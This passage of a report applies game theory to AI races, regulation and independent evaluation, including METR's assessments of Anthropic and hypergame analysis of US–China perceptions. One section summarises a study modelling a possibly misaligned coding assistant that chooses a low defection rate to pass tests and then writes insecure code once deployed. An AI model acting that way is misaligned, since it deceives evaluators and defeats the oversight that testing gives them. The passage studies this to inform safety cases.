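The second list can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose two labs each discover that the next generation of models is likely to escape control, and both keep it secret. A lab that has made this discovery has the stag hunt payoffs from before (T = 2, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), so it should pause only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will. A lab that hasn't made the discovery has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and races. If each lab thinks there is a 40% chance that the other has made the discovery, neither can be more than 40% confident that the other will pause. Both therefore race, even though both know about the danger and would prefer to pause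 together.

Publishing the discovery would make the danger *common knowledge*, meaning that each lab knows about it, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Mutual pausing would then be an equilibrium, even though neither lab would have learned anything new about the models. A regulator who warned each lab separately and in confidence would not create common knowledge.

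### Actions, payoffs and the world

Players can be uncertain about what others have done, what others want or how the world works, and each kind of uncertainty needs a different remedy. Whether a rival has secretly begun a large training run is a question about *actions*, which inspectors or records of chip use can help answer. Whether the rival would stop if everyone else did is a question about *payoffs*, and a serious offer of a joint pause would reveal more about that than inspectors, who are little help here. Whether a model will misbehave after release is a question about the *world*. The developer may know no more than anyone else, in which case only research can help.

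If a developer delays a release without explanation, an outsider can easily mistake the reason. Its tests may have gone badly, its leaders may have become more cautious, or it may be using the model internally and racing as hard as ever.

### A careful or careless developer

When players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, A's choice depends on what A believes about B's payoffs, B's choice depends on what B believes about A's beliefs, and so on, seemingly without end. This regress troubled game theorists until the economist John Harsanyi solved it in 1967 and 1968. He gave each player a *type*, which covers everything the player privately knows, and added an opening move in which chance draws the types from probabilities that all players know. Each player sees only its own type. In the resulting *Bayesian game*, a strategy is a plan for every type the player might be.

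Suppose a regulator thinks a developer is 70% likely to be careful and 30% likely to be careless. Approving a careful developer's model is worth 2 to the regulator, approving a careless developer's model is worth −6, and blocking either is worth 0. The regulator should therefore approve only if it is more than 75% sure that the developer is careful, so without further information it blocks.

Now the regulator sees a test report. A careful developer's model gets a clean report 90% of the time, and a careless developer's model gets one 40% of the time.

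| | Clean report | Worrying report |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer** | 63% | 7% |
| **Careless developer** | 12% | 18% |
| **Chance that the developer is careful, given the report** | 84% | 28% |

The regulator approves after a clean report and blocks after a worrying one. On average, this policy is worth 0.63 × 2 − 0.12 × 6 = 0.54 to the regulator, compared with 0 for blocking everyone.

The calculation assumes that the developer ran the test once. If developers can secretly run it three times and submit the best result, a careful developer gets a clean report 99.9% of the time and a careless one 78.4%. The chance that a developer with a clean report is careful then falls to 74.8%, just below the threshold. Any developer that wants approval will use the extra runs, so a regulator who understands this blocks everyone. Careful developers would therefore benefit if someone independent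 counted the runs.

*Signalling* is another way for careful developers to set themselves apart. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action can reveal a player's type if it costs other types more. Suppose approval is worth 5 to a developer, hosting an outside evaluator costs 1, and the evaluator passes every careful developer. If the evaluator catches 90% of careless developers, a careless developer expects 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5 from inviting it and so won't, which means the invitation alone shows that a developer is careful. If the evaluator catches only 70%, a careless developer expects 0.5 and also invites it. The invitation then no longer separates the two types, although a pass still raises the chance that the developer is careful from 70% to 89%.

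Harsanyi's method needs both sides to agree on the starting probabilities, and players who picture the game differently may not.

### Drawing the information as a diagram

A game tree grows quickly because it repeats the rest of the game on every branch. In the early 2000s, the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced *multi-agent influence diagrams* as a compact alternative. *Chance nodes* stand for facts that no player chooses, *decision nodes* for the players' choices and *utility nodes* for their payoffs. An arrow into a chance or utility node shows what that node depends on. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which shows what the player sees before choosing.

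The table describes a diagram for a release decision with an outside evaluator and a regulator.

| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Chance | Nothing |
| Evidence | Chance | Danger |
| Full report | Evaluator's decision | Evidence |
| Redactions | Developer's decision | Evidence, full report |
| Published report | Chance (follows from its inputs) | Full report, redactions |
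| Release | Developer's decision | Evidence, full report, redactions |
| Response | Regulator's decision | Published report, release |
| Payoffs (one node per player) | Utility | Danger, published report, release, response |

Even if each fact or choice has only two possible values, the matching game tree has 64 endings.

The diagram also shows which decisions depend on which. One decision *relies on* another if the player making it needs to know the rule behind the other to choose well. The regulator's response relies on the developer's redactions, because a published report with little alarming in it could mean that the model is safe or that the developer removed the alarming parts. The redactions also rely on the response, because the developer needs to know how the regulator would respond to each version of the report. Decisions that form a loop like this have to be solved together.

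Adding an information link from the evidence to the regulator's response removes the loop. The regulator can then see what both the developer and the evaluator saw, so it no longer needs to know how the developer redacts or how the evaluator writes. The analyst can solve the regulator's decision first and then work backwards through the developer's and the evaluator's.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2023) extends these diagrams to *causal games*, in which the arrows stand for cause and effect. An analyst can then ask what would happen if part of the game changed, and whether the players would know about the change in time to adapt. For example, a ban on redactions would reveal more of a report that the evaluator had already written, but a developer that knew of the ban in advance might show the evaluator less.

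A diagram of a real evaluation often needs another decision node for the developer's choice of what evidence to provide. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, mainly from information that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

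### When the AI system cannot tell a test from deployment

Koller and Milch's method for solving a diagram assumes *perfect recall*, meaning that players remember everything they have seen and done. That is reasonable for a company but not always for an AI system under test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models an evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI. The evaluator tests one copy of the AI, sees whether it complies or defects, and decides whether to deploy a second copy to act in the real world.

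In a game tree, an *information set* is a group of points that a player cannot tell apart, so the player has to follow the same rule at all of them. If the AI can recognise tests, the test and the deployment are in separate information sets, and it can behave differently in each. If it can't, both are in the same set, even though one comes after the other. The deployed copy is then like a player who has forgotten being tested. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting *imperfect recall*.

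This matters for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and will then use it 10,000 times, but only if it writes no insecure code in the tests. The company initially thinks the assistant is 50% likely to be misaligned, in which case the assistant would aim to write insecure code. The first row below assumes that a misaligned assistant defects, by writing insecure code, at a fixed rate of 1%. The other two rows assume that it chooses its rate strategically.

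| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Insecure outputs if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects 1% of the time, whatever the situation | 0.004% | Under 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Strategic, recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Strategic, cannot tell tests from deployment | 37% | 27% | 10 |

In the last row, an assistant that defects at rate *p* passes with probability (1 − *p*)^1,000 and then produces 10,000*p* insecure outputs. The product of these two numbers is largest when *p* is 1/1,001. So depending on what the assistant knows, the same clean record can support a 1-in-20,000 chance of misalignment, a 27% chance, or no conclusion.

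Doubling the number of tests to 2,000 in the last case would make a misaligned assistant defect less often. The best *p* would fall by half, and the insecure outputs would drop from ten to five. The chance of passing would still be about 37%, so the extra tests would not catch more misaligned assistants. These results depend on the table's assumption that the assistant gets nothing from complying after deployment. If complying were worth even a thousandth as much to it as defecting, it would do best to comply every time. A pass would then be no evidence of alignment, but the deployed assistant would do no harm.

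Anyone who bases a safety case on tests therefore has to justify a claim about who knows what, as well as report a score. Kovařík and colleagues show that if deployment contains signs that could never appear in a test, more tests may make no difference. Tests also can't limit harm that the evaluator can't recognise.

These are toy models, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about a model as results about reality. They also consider the evidence far from conclusive for the view that tests will stop working altogether on superintelligent AI, which might notice far more about its situation.

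### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The access is meant to bring evaluators' understanding of a company's systems closer to the company's own, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says it can't make everything public because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

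By then METR was well into a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) dates METR's access from 12 August to 29 October. That access included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

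METR published its main finding on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

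| Information | Anthropic | METR's team | Rivals, governments and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's overall conclusions | Knows | Knows | Know |
| The most informative evidence | Knows | Knows | Know that it exists, and see a minority of it |
| Which conclusions depend on redacted evidence | Knows | Knows | Know, because METR tells them |
| What the unreleased models are like to use | Knows | Knows only from records and interviews | Don't know |
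| How much of the speed-up is due to AI | Uncertain | Uncertain, estimates about 80% | Uncertain, and can't check the estimate |

The first row is common knowledge. The last row is partly uncertainty about the world, which full disclosure would not remove. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

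The gap between the second and third columns was already visible in August. Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR had access to the private version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A government that read only the public version therefore had less reason to act.

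The formal terms of an evaluation are a poor guide to how much readers will learn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, and Anthropic redacted nothing. However, they based the review only on the internal risk report, so they had seen much less than METR had for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies. The information redacted from that report was not important to its conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. An evaluator with deeper access can report more, but the company also has more to redact.

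The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if a seller can prove its claims at no cost, buyers should treat silence as bad news, because a seller with good news would share it. The same argument applies to redactions, but it fails when there is another reason to withhold the information. Anthropic's stated reason is that the missing information could help other developers speed up, which would be true whether the evidence was alarming or reassuring. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one, which may be right but can't be inferred from the redactions alone.

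Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had objected to this kind of arrangement six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Most readers will know what a pass or a fail means when an auditor applies an agreed method, but without such a method they need the evidence to judge the auditor's reasoning.

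Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Sharing that copy would add one information link to the diagram, from METR's full report to the committee, and none to Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic's stated reason for refusing is much weaker against this request than against publication, unless it expects the committee to leak the report.

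### When more information makes a race more dangerous

Anthropic's concern about helping its rivals has some theoretical support. Using the race model described earlier, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger tends to rise as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams under their formulas, where *e* is enmity and μ is the importance of skill.

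| What the teams know about capabilities | Risk if *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Risk if *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Each knows its own | 33% | 56% |
| Both know both | 42% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead of its rival gains little by cutting corners on safety, because a small cut changes the result only if the two teams are almost level. But a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up to win.

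Suppose both capabilities are public and the leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower has to lower its safety to just under *s* minus the gap in capability. Winning is worth about *s* − gap to the follower, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It overtakes if *es* is larger than the gap, so the leader stays ahead only if its safety level is at most gap/*e*. With *e* = 1, a gap of 0.2 limits the leader to a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. A gap of 0.8 leaves a 20% risk, and a gap of 1 or more leaves none.

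Publishing capabilities is therefore dangerous when the teams turn out to be close and reassuring when they are far apart. In the right-hand column of the table, two teams that already know their own strength become safer on average when they learn each other's. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager similarly find that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on how close the rivals prove to be. Their model leaves room for luck, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model even the smallest lead guarantees a win. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive.

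METR's headline finding is information of this kind, since rivals can learn from it how fast Anthropic is moving. In these models, a lab has less reason to cut corners if it concludes that it is far behind, and more if it thinks it is nearly level. A rival could use the redacted evidence, by contrast, to speed up its own research, which would narrow the gap itself and make the race more dangerous. The redactions may therefore reduce risk, but they also protect Anthropic's lead, and a company that cared only about its lead would have made the same ones.

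None of these results is a reason to hide evidence that a technology is dangerous or that a rival has stopped. In the example, labs A and B both raced because neither knew what the other had found. An evaluator could confirm that a lab is keeping to a pause, or publish a newly discovered danger, without revealing how capable the lab's best model is.

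## When the players see different games

The two labs that kept their discoveries secret were unsure about each other, but they knew what was possible and how likely it was. Real decision-makers can be wrong about both. A government may be convinced that its rival wants to race when the rival would rather stop, or it may never have thought of what the rival is about to do. Peter Bennett, a British operational researcher, introduced *hypergames* in 1977 to analyse such conflicts. A hypergame is a set of games, one for each player, that describe how each player sees the situation.

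### Solving a hypergame

An analyst with two players, A and B, takes four steps:

1. Write down the game as A sees it, including the options and payoffs that A thinks B has. Then do the same for B.
2. Solve each of these games separately.
3. Combine the choice A makes in A's game with the choice B makes in B's game.
4. Compare the result with what each player expected.

Suppose two countries both have stag hunt payoffs, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Each wrongly believes that the other has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0.

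| | A's picture | B's picture | Actual game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's payoffs** | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| **B's payoffs** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| **Equilibria** | Both race | Both race | Both race; both pause |

A believes racing is B's dominant strategy, so A expects B to race and races too. B reasons the same way about A. Both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both paused.

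Step 4 shows why such a mistake can last. Each country expected the other to race, and both did. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems*, a 2018 paper, points out that players have no reason to revise their pictures of the game as long as everyone does what the others expect. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, call an outcome a *hypergame Nash equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium in every player's picture of the game, as mutual racing is here.

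A mistaken suspicion can lead both countries to race even if neither is certain of it. If a country thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, these payoffs make pausing worth 4*q* and racing worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so pausing is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. If each country thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival always races, *q* is at most 50%. Even at 50%, pausing is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so both race. Pausing can make sense for either country only if it thinks the chance that its rival always races is below one-third.

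Harsanyi's method doesn't fit this case, because the two countries start from different probabilities. Each country knows it would pause if the other did, but the other country puts the chance that it would at 50%.

### Learning that the rival is mistaken

The example is a *first-level* hypergame, because neither country realises that they see the game differently. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception (Technical Report)* (2021) defines a *second-level* hypergame as a hypergame in which one player has noticed the difference and can reason about how the other sees the game.

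Suppose A learns from a reliable source that B would gladly pause if A did, but that B is convinced A will always race. B is about to race because of that belief, so A's best response is still to race unless it can correct the belief. A now has a reason to invite inspectors or show B its plans, which would have seemed pointless while A thought B would race regardless.

A player who notices the difference can also exploit it, especially if the rival has overlooked an option.

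### Wrong payoffs and missing options

A wrong belief about payoffs can make a threat backfire. In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis describes how Theodore Roosevelt warned the two sides in a Cuban conflict that he would send troops if they raided American property. Both sides thought American troops would help them, so the threat gave them a reason to attack.

*Unawareness* is a different kind of mistake, in which someone leaves an option or a player out of their picture of the game. The standard example is the fall of France in 1940, which Bennett and Malcolm Dando analysed as a hypergame in 1979. Germany launched a major armoured attack through the Ardennes forest, which French commanders had not seriously considered. Hypergame theorists call such an outcome a *strategic surprise*.

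In an AI version, two countries, A and B, might have the stag hunt payoffs above and have agreed to pause. B watches for new releases and sees none. But A has a third option that B has not thought of. It can release nothing and secretly use a powerful new model to speed up its own research. If A does this while B pauses, A gets 5 and B gets 0. If B races, A gets the same payoff as it would from racing openly.

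| | Outcome B expects | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **B is unaware of the secret option** | Both pause: 4 each | A races secretly: A gets 5, B gets 0 |
| **B is aware of it** | Both race: 2 each | Both race: 2 each |

More evidence about A's releases would not have helped B, because B had not considered the missing option and so had no probability to correct. Someone would have had to suggest the option first. An analyst who assigns the wrong probability to a rival's preferences, by contrast, can correct it as evidence comes in.

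A player can also be unaware of another player. If A knows about a third developer that is close to a release and B doesn't, A's refusal to pause will look to B like a preference for racing. B is then wrong about A's payoffs because it doesn't know about the third developer.

People's picture of the game can also include things that don't exist. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the politicians had feared.

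Bennett designed the hypergame framework to analyse past conflicts. A weakness of using it for diagnosis is that an analyst who already knows the outcome can nearly always invent a version of the game for each player that would explain it. Such an explanation carries little weight without separate evidence of what the players believed.

### Cold War surveys

Bennett and Dando (1982), in *The arms race as a hypergame*, built several simple models of the nuclear arms race from different assumptions about how each side saw it. The psychologist Scott Plous tried to find out which perceptions the two sides actually had. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, combined survey data from the US Senate with answers from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both countries' political declarations. He concluded that the superpowers were probably in a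 *perceptual dilemma*, in which each side:

- prefers mutual disarmament to every other outcome
- wants above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms
- believes that the other side would most like to arm alone.

In this report's notation, each side's highest payoff is R and its lowest is S, but each thinks the other's highest payoff is T. The two countries in the worked example are in this position.

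In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) also surveyed members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, asking them to estimate what Soviet and American leaders wanted. He again found that a perceptual dilemma fitted better than a prisoner's dilemma.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Senators had reason to describe their own side's aims generously, and neither the Soviet stand-ins nor foreign legislators could know what Soviet leaders privately preferred. A survey of Australian federal parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace groups, however, found that respondents more often saw a prisoner's dilemma between the superpowers than a perceptual one. Plous himself accepted that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. If he was right about both periods, the game changed during the arms race, and someone relying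 on an old diagnosis would have missed the change.

### Misreading a game in plain view

People can misunderstand a game even when nobody hides anything from them. In *Playing the wrong game*, Devetag and Warglien (2008) gave 68 students at the University of Trento two minutes per game to build four games out of coloured squares. A darker square meant a better outcome for the student, and a larger one meant a better outcome for the opponent. The students then played the games as they had built them, but earned money according to the correct versions.

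| Game | How the two players' rankings relate | Students who built it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Identical | 87% |
| Pure conflict | Exactly opposite | 78% |
| Chicken | Partly opposed | 66% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Partly opposed, in a more tangled way | 51% |

Devetag and Warglien classified 23 of the students' incorrect versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The real game mixes conflict with common interest, but in nine of these versions the players' interests were exactly opposed, and in five they were identical. Twenty of the 23 students chose a best response to the game they had built. Eight of the 23 cooperated, seven of them because cooperation was the rational choice in their mistaken version. An observer who assumed that they had understood the game would have taken them for altruists.

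The difficulty seems to come from keeping two rankings in mind at once. An earlier experiment with 70 people used the same kinds of squares without mentioning games, and only 44% produced the arrangement that matches a prisoner's dilemma. Officials have more than two minutes and can write the payoffs down, so they should make fewer of these errors. But an official who talks about a race in which one side's gain is always the other's loss may be making the same simplification.

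People also tend to see the same few games in different conflicts. Nir Halevy, a psychologist at Stanford, and his colleagues asked people to describe conflicts as two-by-two tables. More than 70% produced one of four games, according to an interview with him in Stanford GSB (2013). Three were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. In the fourth, *maximising difference*, cooperating gives each side its best result, and the only reason to compete is to do better than the other side. These four games account for 16 of the 576 possible tables, or less than 3%. Halevy, Chou and Murnighan (2011), in *Games Groups Play*, add that the parties to one conflict may describe it as different games, and that their descriptions influence how they act. When an official calls a situation a prisoner's dilemma, an analyst should therefore ask what ranking of outcomes the official has in mind.

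### The name of the game

Devetag and Warglien suspect that people rely more on superficial cues when a game is complicated. The best-known evidence that such cues affect play comes from two experiments that Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published in 2004. They had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, but told some that it was the "Wall Street Game" and others that it was the "Community Game". In the first experiment, 48 male Stanford students played seven rounds, according to study notes on Coconote. About two-thirds cooperated under the community name and about one-third under the Wall Street name. According to a 2024 teaching note from the law school Mitchell Hamline, most people who played under the Wall Street name finished with fewer points. The second experiment, with Israeli pilots, also found a large effect.

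People who knew the players had predicted who would cooperate. Their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. A rival's former colleagues may likewise forecast its behavior poorly, because they may know its character well and still overlook how it sees the situation.

A game's name could affect how people play by changing what they want or what they expect of others. The economist Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested this in 2012 and found that the name's effect disappeared when the players moved one after the other. A second mover who can see the first mover's choice doesn't have to guess it, so the name had probably changed the players' expectations (*q* in this report) and not their payoffs.

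### Does talk of an AI race help to cause one?

If what a situation is called changes what players expect of each other, calling AI development a race could make racing more likely. Suppose each country in the worked example initially believes there is a 30% chance that the other will race no matter what and a 70% chance that it will pause. Pausing then has an expected payoff of 2.8 and racing 2.7, so both pause. If talk of a race raises the 30% to 50%, both race, and each will think the talk was right.

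American officials do talk this way. Bessent has predicted that "the Chinese won't pause", and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little public sign, in what China says or does, that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Neither China nor the US has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The paper quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".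 Some of them probably believe it, but others may be exaggerating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation. The paper warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

This is reasonable evidence about China's public conduct up to October 2026, but a secret programme would leave little public trace. The paper also cites an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. It covers much less about how Chinese officials see American aims, which an analyst would need for the other half of the hypergame. Nobody seems to have put Plous's questions about AI to officials in both countries, though such a survey would not be hard to design. *Subjective game structures* (Fischer, Avrashi and Givon, 2024) mentions a 2012 study that asked Americans to rate four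 outcomes of a conflict between the United States and China, first for themselves and then as they thought the average Chinese citizen would.

The main reply to the claim about race talk is that some rivals do prefer to race. The psychologist Morton Deutsch thinks American leaders were probably right to expect that the Soviet Union would test a hydrogen bomb and exploit the advantage if it developed one first. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead either way. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that supports a strong nuclear force, argues more broadly that rivals did not match American restraint and sometimes did the opposite.

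These cases show that restraint can fail, but they don't always show why. Sakharov's account allows for two explanations. Soviet leaders may have thought American restraint was a trick, in which case they misjudged the United States, as in a perceptual dilemma. Or they may have thought it was weakness and wanted to exploit it, in which case they had prisoner's dilemma preferences.

Talk of a race can be both accurate and harmful. An analyst who thinks a rival is racing should say what it has done and what it would probably do if others stopped, because the word "race" describes only what it has done so far.

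### Checking a picture of a rival

It makes sense for decision-makers to check first whether their own view of the game is stable. Fischer and colleagues developed a way to do this with 141 participants, who each read about fictional conflicts and took one side. The participants named two courses of action for each side and listed the consequences of each of the four outcomes. They then rated the consequences by choosing pictures, such as jars with more or less sand, first for their own side and then for the other. Most repeated the exercise about a week later. For four of the conflicts, the two versions scored between 7.3 and 8.4 on average on a similarity scale with a maximum of 10, where random pairs of games scored about 5.4. For two others, the versions were no more alike than random games. Members of a negotiating team could each do this exercise separately and compare their results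 before meeting the other side.

**Direct contact** lets each side ask the other how it ranks the outcomes and what it thinks its rival wants. The second question is more useful in a perceptual dilemma. If Chinese officials say that the United States would exploit any pause, American officials learn of a belief they can try to change. A rival may exaggerate its fears to win concessions, so it helps to hear the same account from scientists, military officers and diplomats who speak separately.

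**Third parties** can read a rival's proposals with less hostility. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002), Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians. A government could guard against this by removing the names from a rival's AI proposal, mixing it with allies' proposals and asking analysts to rate them all. Third parties have their own preconceptions, as the conflicting Australian surveys suggest, so it is better to ask several. Role-play, in which a team plays the rival, can also reveal options that everyone has missed.

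**Predictions stated in advance** stop people from interpreting every event to fit what they already believe. The political scientist Ole Holsti found that John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State for most of the 1950s, attributed friendly Soviet behaviour to weakness, so it didn't count against his belief that the Soviets were hostile, while hostile acts confirmed that belief.

Suppose an analyst thinks a rival is equally likely to have stag hunt payoffs or to race whatever happens. Before proposing mutual inspections, the analyst writes down a 70% chance that the first type of rival would accept and a 20% chance that the second would. If the rival accepts, the chance that it has stag hunt payoffs rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.10), or 78%. If it refuses, the chance falls to 27%. With the payoffs above, acceptance justifies a pause, as long as a stag hunt rival would be confident enough to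 pause too.

A player can also test its view of which game it is in by cooperating first. In an experiment, Plous (1987), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, compared a strategy that matched the other side's moves with one that cooperated unconditionally before it started matching. The cooperative opening increased cooperation more in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, so the other side's response to it is evidence of which game the players are in. For the nuclear arms race, Plous recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives.

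The time limit keeps the potential loss from the test small. If the payoffs above are for one month, a country that pauses alone for a month gets 0 instead of 2. If its rival then joins, it gets 4 instead of 2 in every later month. If the rival is as likely to join as not, the test is worthwhile when the joint pause would last more than two months. This assumes that the country can resume racing where it left off, and a government that believes a month's lead could be decisive will not accept that assumption.

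## Deciding whether the situation repeats

A month-long trial pause is worthwhile only if later months follow in which both sides can benefit from a joint pause. Likewise, fear of retaliation can deter a player from cheating only if it expects to meet its rival again. Two countries with prisoner's dilemma payoffs may therefore hold back for years if they expect repeated rounds but race immediately if they expect a single decisive one, even though they rank the outcomes the same way in both cases.

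### Four tests

In a *repeated game*, players face the same kind of choice again and again, and each can respond to what the others did before. Repetition can support restraint if the situation passes four tests:

1. The same players will meet again.
2. Each player can see what the others did.
3. The others can respond to a breach before it has paid off.
4. Nobody knows in advance which round will be the last.

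Many AI decisions pass some of these tests and fail others.

| Test | Public model releases | Secret training runs | Letting an AI system take over AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same players again? | Yes, for the leading labs | Yes | Not if one lab gets out of reach |
| Past moves visible? | Yes, from launch day | Only with good monitoring | Mostly to people inside the company |
| Time to respond? | Usually | Depends on how fast a lead grows | Perhaps not |
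| Last round unknown? | Yes | Yes | Players may expect this round to be the last |

The fourth test matters because a known ending can prevent restraint even in the first round. Suppose A and B agree to pause for exactly ten months, with monthly payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Neither can retaliate after month ten, so both race in that month. In month nine, both foresee that they will race in month ten whatever they do now, so they race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An agreement that runs until somebody withdraws avoids the problem because it has no final month to reason back from. In a stag hunt, even a fixed end date does no harm, since neither side gains by racing while the other pauses.

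### How much the future has to count

The simplest way to enforce a pause in a repeated game is *grim trigger*, a strategy in which each player pauses as long as everyone has paused and races forever after any breach. Whether it works depends on the *continuation factor*, *d*, which is how much the next round counts relative to this one. It equals a player's patience multiplied by the chance that there is a next round. If a lab values next quarter 95% as much as this one and puts the chance that the contest continues at 80%, *d* is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

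A player who keeps pausing gets R now, *d*R in the next round, *d*²R in the one after and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − *d*). A player who cheats gets T once and P from then on, which adds up to T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Pausing is at least as good if

R/(1 − *d*) ≥ T + *d*P/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives R ≥ (1 − *d*)T + *d*P, and rearranging gives

*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold for *d* is 2/4 = 0.5. A bigger temptation raises it, to 0.75 if T is 9 and 0.89 if T is 20. The threat is believable because mutual racing is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so a player loses nothing by carrying it out once the other side is racing.

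Passing the threshold makes a lasting pause possible but doesn't make one likely. The *folk theorem* (Abraham and colleagues cite the 1986 version by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin) shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including mutual pausing and taking turns to race, which brings each side about 2.5 per round with these payoffs. Racing in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. An analyst who finds that *d* is 0.8 still has to ask whether the players expect each other to start pausing.

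Grim trigger is also unforgiving. If monitors wrongly report a breach in 5% of rounds, a pause collapses after 20 rounds on average even if nobody cheats. A shorter punishment can be enough to deter cheating. A player gains 2 in the round when it cheats, then loses 2 in each round of mutual racing compared with pausing. At *d* = 0.8, two rounds of punishment reduce its payoff by 1.6 + 1.28 = 2.88, which outweighs the gain, but one round reduces it by only 1.6.

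### When a breach takes time to discover

So far the rival has responded in the round after the breach. If it takes *k* rounds to discover the breach and respond, the cheater gets T for *k* rounds before its payoff drops to P. The condition becomes R ≥ (1 − *d*^*k*)T + *d*^*k*P, so

*d*^*k* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

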